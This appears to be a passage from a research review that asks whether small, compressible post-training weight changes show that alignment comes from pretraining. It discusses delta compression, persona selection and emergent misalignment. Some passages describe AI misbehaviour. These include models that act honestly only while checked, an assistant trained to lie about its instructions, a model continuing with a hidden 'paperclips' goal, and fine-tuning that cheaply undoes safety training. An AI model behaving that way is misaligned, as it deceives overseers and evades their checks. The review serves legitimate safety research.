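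Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) present Delta-DCT in *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images*. The method cuts each delta matrix into square patches and applies the transform used in JPEG images. It then stores the more important half of the patches at two bits per entry and only an average for each of the others. They tested it on a version of Llama Guard, a Meta model for flagging unsafe content, and on OLMo-2 13B after supervised fine-tuning.

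The clearest result is on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's score from 40.9 to 68.0. Untuned signs kept 80% of that gain, and Delta-DCT kept 95% to 105%, depending on patch size. On TruthfulQA, OLMo-2 gained only four points from fine-tuning, and the compressed versions kept 63% to 88% of that gain.

The SafetyBench scores are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard from 73.8 to 76.4, but the compressed version with untuned signs scored 79.4. That is 3.0 points above the fine-tuned model, a larger gain than the 2.6 points from fine-tuning itself, so the compressed version can't be reproducing the effect of fine-tuning faithfully.

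Few studies test how often a chat model refuses harmful requests after its delta from the pretrained base is compressed, and none appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The main delta-compression papers also don't measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have studied refusal after compressing a whole model. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, measures how often harmful requests succeed after pruning or quantization. But those methods change the base weights along with the delta, so the results can't show whether the delta alone was compressible.

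### When compression removes harmful training

The closest experiment on deltas compresses the changes from harmful fine-tuning rather than from alignment training. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a customer fine-tunes a safe chat model on harmful examples and the company hosting it compresses the weight changes with BitDelta. They used Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

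The delta in this experiment is the weight change from the chat model to the harmful version, not from a pretrained base to a chat model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings for one of the training sets and the share of the increase in harmfulness that remained after compression.

| Chat model | Before harmful training | After | After, with compressed delta | Share kept |
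|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 73% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.92 | – |

Harmful training barely affected Qwen2 on these requests, so its result is uninformative. In the Llama models, compression removed most of the harm. Standard compression of the whole model left the ratings almost unchanged.

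Liu, Sun and colleagues also examined the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with the logit lens, which converts a layer's output into word predictions. In the original chat model, refusal words became more likely in the later layers. Harmful training weakened this pattern, and compressing the delta restored it. They conclude that compression reduces what the model learned from the harmful examples and so preserves the original safety training.

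This is good news for the hosting company, but it counts against treating compression as neutral. A neutral method would reproduce whatever behaviour training had added, good or bad. Here, compression lost nearly all of a large behaviour change.

Compression also preserved some effects of the training much better than others. The same harmful training happened to raise Llama 2 7B Chat's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 48.2% to 56.0%. The compressed version scored 53.0%, so it kept 62% of that gain but only 1% of the harmfulness. Anyone who judged the compressed delta by TriviaQA alone would have missed the loss of nearly all the harmfulness.

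The 13B chat model scored 54.3% on TriviaQA before harmful training and 45.4% after it. Compressing its delta lowered the score further, to 41.2%, so compression does not simply move a model partway back to where it started.

The safety benefit depends on the starting model. Compression made the Llama models safer by bringing them closer to a chat model that already refused harmful requests. A pretrained base hasn't been trained to refuse them, so if compressing an ordinary chat delta moved the model back towards its base, refusals would weaken. Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't test that case.

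A pilot study suggests that desirable changes can disappear in a similar way. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues to give it a distinctive conversational style, then rounded the whole model to eight bits. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2.

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.215 | 1.501 |
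| Fine-tuned | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Rounded to 8 bits by the standard method | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Rounded with the smallest squared error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Rounded to preserve the signs of the changes | 1.718 | 1.380 |

The standard method lost 42% of the gain in style, while general ability stayed about the same. Choosing the rounding scale with the smallest squared error removed almost the entire gain. Yu, Tang and colleagues explain this with the example of a weight that fine-tuning moves from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding it to the nearest whole number gives 5 and erases the change, while rounding it up to 6 would preserve the direction of the change but produce a larger error.

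The experiment probably exaggerates the usual effect of 8-bit rounding. DeepSeek released V3's weights in an 8-bit format, so rounding may have returned many of the weights to exactly their old values. This could also explain why whole-model compression erased the style here but not the harmful behaviour in the Llama models. Even so, a model can keep its general scores while losing the behaviour that post-training added.

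### Different answers behind equal scores

A compressed model can match the original's score while getting different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. If a share a of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share b goes from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = b-a, \qquad \text{flips} = a+b$$

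Accuracy stays the same when as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, however many change. Dutta and colleagues compared six ways of quantizing whole models on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Compression errors turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 70B Chat's preferred option led the runner-up by 0.758 in probability when the model was right and by 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn a narrower lead. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

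Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It loses 30 right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If half of those changes are to the correct option, it gains 26. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Flips matter more when a model writes at length. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation. On GSM8K, where the model must write out its reasoning, two of the methods flipped between 12% and 30% of answers.

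Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, also found that answers change more than accuracy does, using public records of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

These studies compressed whole models, but gains and losses on individual answers can also cancel out in the average when only the delta is compressed. D-QRELO kept 101% of the 30B Qwen3 model's gain on IFEval, but the compressed model may not have followed the same instructions as the original. Only a comparison of individual answers could show whether it did, and Li and colleagues report averages.

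Which answers change can matter more for safety than how many change. Suppose a chat model complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its compressed version complies with a different 50. Both refuse 95% of the time, but the compressed model complies with 50 requests that the original refused when the developer tested it.

A developer who wants to show that compression left the refusal rate alone also needs enough test prompts. Singh gives a formula for this. If d is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models behaves correctly, and m is the largest difference in the overall rate that the developer will accept, the test needs about

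$$n = 6.18\,\frac{d}{m^2}$$

prompts. This assumes that the true difference is zero, and gives the test an 80% chance of confirming it at the usual 5% error level. If the models differ on 5% of harmful requests, showing that their refusal rates are within one percentage point of each other takes about 3,100 prompts. With 100 prompts, the number that Liu, Sun and colleagues used, the same disagreement would support a margin of only about 5.6 points. That is enough to detect the large changes they saw in the Llama models, but not to show that a compressed chat model is as safe as the original.

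## Does a small change mean that alignment came from pretraining?

The last step of the argument from compression is that if post-training added little information, the base model must already have had the aligned behaviour. But a base model can have a behaviour in different senses. It might behave well whenever someone asks it an ordinary question, or it might be able to behave well but do so reliably only after a prompt or some training has selected that behaviour from the many others it can produce.

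### Selecting a character

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, thought of alignment as choosing a format. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, apply a similar idea to characters. A base model has to predict speeches, forum arguments and dialogue in novels, and to do this well, it has to represent the speakers' goals and temperaments. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. A chat model writes the lines of one persona, the Assistant, and post-training adjusts what that persona is like.

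Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, describes post-training as refining the Assistant "but not fundamentally changing its nature".

Much of the evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and adding that direction while the model writes strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in pretraining still have this effect on the finished chat model. Marks and colleagues also cite work on an "Assistant axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others. It exists in base models too, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

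These results show that chat models reuse parts that pretraining built. They are weaker evidence about how the base model behaves by default. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that post-training "only tunes [the] volume" of a persona, but users encounter the persona at the strength post-training has set. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may find reused representations more easily than ones that post-training created, which would make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is.

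They also report that some AI developers believe post-training teaches little that is fundamentally new, but they call the question very poorly understood. In one experiment they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which supports the belief. But in another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch.

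### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is a matter of style. They froze every layer of a base model except the output layer, so that the next-token scores became:

$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, f_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here f_base(x) is the state that the frozen layers compute from the text so far. Chen and colleagues trained only ΔW, to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. They call whatever a model can learn this way superficial knowledge, because it changes which words the model chooses but not how it processes the text.

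On average, the two Llama 2 models they tested recovered 58% of the gain from chat training on GSM8K and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, measured here as the share of written answers that were both true and informative. The table gives retention for each model, calculated from their scores.

| Base model | GSM8K gain (points) | Kept | TruthfulQA gain (points) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.3 | 53% | 34 | 94% |
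| Llama 2 13B | 25.8 | 62% | 48 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.6 | 25% | 42 | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 8.5 | 38% | 34 | 74% |

The mathematics result depends heavily on the model. The TruthfulQA result varies less between models, although it is based on only 100 test questions. Chen and colleagues also trained the layer on the chat models' answers to other questions from the same benchmarks, so the scores don't show how well the change would work on unfamiliar requests.

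In one of their examples, a new output layer got the base model to work through a problem in steps but didn't get it to the right answer. The problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" instead of a heading and worked out the three subtotals correctly, but it added them up wrong and got $894. The chat model got the same subtotals and the right total, $694.

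The opening words mattered because a model reads its own output as it writes. Once it has begun a worked solution, the frozen layers tend to continue one. A change of style can therefore bring out an ability that the base model rarely used, but here it didn't correct the addition. Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and that the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. It was less effective later in the answer. They conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

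A change that is superficial in this sense can still take many bits to describe. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights for each of 32,000 tokens, or about 131 million, and storing a 16-bit change to each takes 2.1 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial. TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, a far smaller change, but they affect the layers that Chen and colleagues kept frozen.

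### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

*Logit Grafting* (2026) leaves the larger model's weights alone. It runs a small base model and its post-trained version alongside a larger base model. At each token it takes the difference between the small models' scores and adds it to the larger model's:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{small, post}} - \ell_{\text{small, base}})$$

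The constant α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the larger model's probability for each token by a ratio:

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{small, post}}(y)}{p_{\text{small, base}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose post-training halved the small model's probability of starting an answer with "The", from 60% to 30%, and doubled its probability of starting with "To", from 20% to 40%. If the larger model gives "The" 50% and "To" 30%, multiplying by these ratios with α = 1 gives 0.25 and 0.60, so "To" becomes more than twice as likely as "The".

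Grafting the change from a 1.5B model onto a 7B base model of the same family recovered 84% to 92% of the gap to the fully post-trained 7B model on mathematics tests. The graft altered only 4% to 13% of the tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain. A change from a small Qwen model also raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3 8B, which belongs to a different family, by 15%. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues use the same kind of arithmetic in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* to get long reasoning, with backtracking and self-checking, from a large model that had not been trained to reason that way.

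The low share of altered tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few tokens can decide the answer, and a 300-token solution would have 12 to 39 altered tokens. In the donut problem, the base model would have written an 8 where the chat model wrote the 6 in $694. A graft could therefore supply a correct calculation as well as a style. The method also doesn't show that the change fits in a small number of bits, since it needs two extra models with 1.5 billion weights each.

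A better argument for selection is that the grafted 7B model sometimes outperformed the small post-trained model that supplied the change. That extra ability must have come from the larger base model.

### How good does the adapted model have to be?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), and Lambert, in his book on RLHF, tested the hypothesis by looking at how quickly fine-tuning stops helping. They reasoned that if a base model already has the knowledge and capabilities for a task, a little fine-tuning should bring it close to its best performance. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, these critics found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

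In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra reports that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning gives the model the style of multi-step reasoning, though not always the right answer. Further examples help, but each adds less for its cost. Reinforcement learning can then target accuracy, because the model has already learned the style. This agrees with the donut example, where the new output layer produced the steps but got the sum wrong.

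Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should specify a level of performance. A short program can be enough for a pretrained model to score well on school arithmetic, while a nearly perfect score may require a much longer one. By their definition, the number of bits a task requires never falls as the required score rises.

The reply keeps the hypothesis tenable by narrowing it, but the narrower version is less reassuring for safety. If a service handles a million harmful requests, a model that refuses 99% of them complies with 10,000, and one that refuses 99.99% complies with 100. A developer can't infer how many bits the higher standard takes from knowing that few are enough for the lower one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of "adapting" a model to a task instead of "aligning" it, to avoid confusion with AI safety.

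### Twenty bits for one behaviour in a million

Even if post-training did add very few bits, the conclusion about alignment would not follow. Suppose a model can already produce N different behaviours, and someone numbers them in a list. Picking one means giving its number, which takes

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

Picking one behaviour from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, whatever the behaviours are. If the list includes a scrupulous assistant and a skilled fraudster, picking either one takes the same number of bits. With only two options, such as refusing harmful requests or complying with them, the choice takes one bit.

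A file of a few hundred bits can therefore pick out one option from an enormous number. The short arithmetic program for Olmo3 32B leaves roughly 650 bits for a prompt, and there are more than 10¹⁹⁵ different 650-bit strings.

If some behaviours are more likely than others, specifying one with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, just as encoding a token does in arithmetic coding. A short description therefore shows that the behaviour was not astronomically unlikely in the base model. But 20 bits still corresponds to a probability of about one in a million, and a model that answered honestly that rarely would not be honest by default.

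Even the claim that the base model could already do it needs an extra assumption, because a short training program, like the rules of chess, can take a long computation to produce its result. The log₂ N argument applies when the behaviours on the list are ready for use, which a low bit count can't establish.

Chen and colleagues also tested the base models, which allows a direct check for refusal. They gave each version 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and had GPT rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

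| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 80% | 92% | 29% |
| Base model with example answers in the prompt | 7% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 82% | 68% | 17% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Official chat model | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A prompt lowered the rate for Llama 2 7B from 66% to 7% without changing any weights, so the base model could easily be made to refuse, though it usually didn't. The LIMA row shows that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily bring out this behavior. The LIMA examples taught the format of a helpful assistant but included very few harmful requests, and the Llama 2 models did slightly worse after training on them.

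A base model has no single default behaviour because its answers depend on the preceding text, so posing the requests differently might change the first row. This is another reason to test base models directly instead of inferring their behaviour from the size of the weight change.

### Small changes for the worse

If a small update were evidence that good behaviour came from pretraining, it would also be evidence that bad behaviour did. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo a chat model's safety training, and ten examples of a few hundred tokens compress to several thousand bits.

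*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, comes even closer to a pure choice between opposites. The method starts with two small fine-tunes of one model, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite, and subtracts one weight delta from the other:

$$w = \Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-}$$

Adding the direction w to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. The researchers used such directions to reduce sycophancy and, in another experiment, to make a model misaligned. The direction can be a large file, but once an engineer has it, changing its sign is enough to switch between strengthening and weakening the behaviour.

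A narrow change in training can also have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also expresses a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by selection. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, so that writing it meant following instructions, training on the same code no longer produced the broad misalignment.

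In the LessWrong comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the reader said, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look like accidents, because the security holes appear for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed and asked for predictions made in advance. Whoever is right about the cause, the experiment shows that harmful behaviour can be as easy to reach as helpful behaviour.

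### The case for optimism

Optimists can still make a strong argument from selection. Human writing describes honesty, care and good judgement in far more detail than any developer could put into a set of rules. If pretraining has built a usable representation of a decent person, post-training only has to select it. A whole character should also generalise. An assistant that learns to be honest in a thousand training conversations would be honest in situations that training didn't cover, for the same reason that models trained to write insecure code became malicious in other contexts.

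A simple model shows how little evidence this might take. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning works roughly like conditioning, in which each training example raises the probability of the characters likely to have written it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{character})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{other characters})}$$

Suppose a character starts with odds of one in a million, and every example is twice as likely to come from it as from the alternatives. Each example then supplies one bit of evidence. After 20 examples the character is as likely as all the others together, and after 27 its probability is above 99%.

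Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view is probably too strong. In one of their tests, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless dice problem or a harmful task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome about 50%. A model that merely predicted the user's words should not favour either outcome.

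Selection would also make dangerous behaviour easier to recognise. Marks and colleagues expect such behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, which researchers can study in ordinary text. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives preliminary evidence that researchers can detect emergent misalignment by measuring how similar a fine-tuning update is to an "evil" weight direction, even if the model never misbehaves during training or testing.

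The best support for the claim that alignment came from pretraining comes from experiments that change the pretraining itself. Marks and colleagues cite one by Tice and others (2026), who added more descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. Experiments like this can show that pretraining shapes an assistant's conduct, which measuring the size of a delta cannot do.

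### The case for worry

The same formula shows how selection could go wrong. An honest assistant and one that acts honestly only while people are checking might give the same answers in training. The ratio would then be 1, and the examples would supply log₂ 1 = 0 bits for choosing between them, however many examples there were. The odds would stay where pretraining left them, and the developer might not know what they are.

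Training can also favour the wrong character by accident. Marks and colleagues describe an assistant that must keep its operating instructions secret. It could claim to have none, or it could say that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the researchers expect that rewarding the first would make the Assistant more willing to lie.

No one chose the characters in the pretraining text with an assistant in mind, either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas and give it values nobody intended. Fiction about AI also contributes such values. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible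 that post-training had encouraged that goal.

Some traits that developers want are rare in human writing. Few characters are comfortable with being switched off or have to cooperate with many copies of themselves. If post-training can only select among characters learned in pretraining, it will have trouble producing these traits. Marks and colleagues recommend writing them into the training data in advance.

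Releasing a model's weights creates a related problem, because a base model that needs only a few thousand bits of added information to behave well may need equally few to gain dangerous abilities, and anyone who has the weights can supply them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model shortens the program needed for an unsafe task.

The selection account may fit future models less well, which Anthropic names as one of its two main uncertainties. The other is how much of a model's behaviour the account explains today. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to make models less like their base models, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects reinforcement learning to distort the existing Assistant gradually instead of replacing it with another character. In the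 exchange that followed, one of the post's authors asked whether this meant that the Assistant would still descend from a human persona but no longer resemble any in the pretraining text. Research on characters in that text would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, even if its weight change still compressed well.
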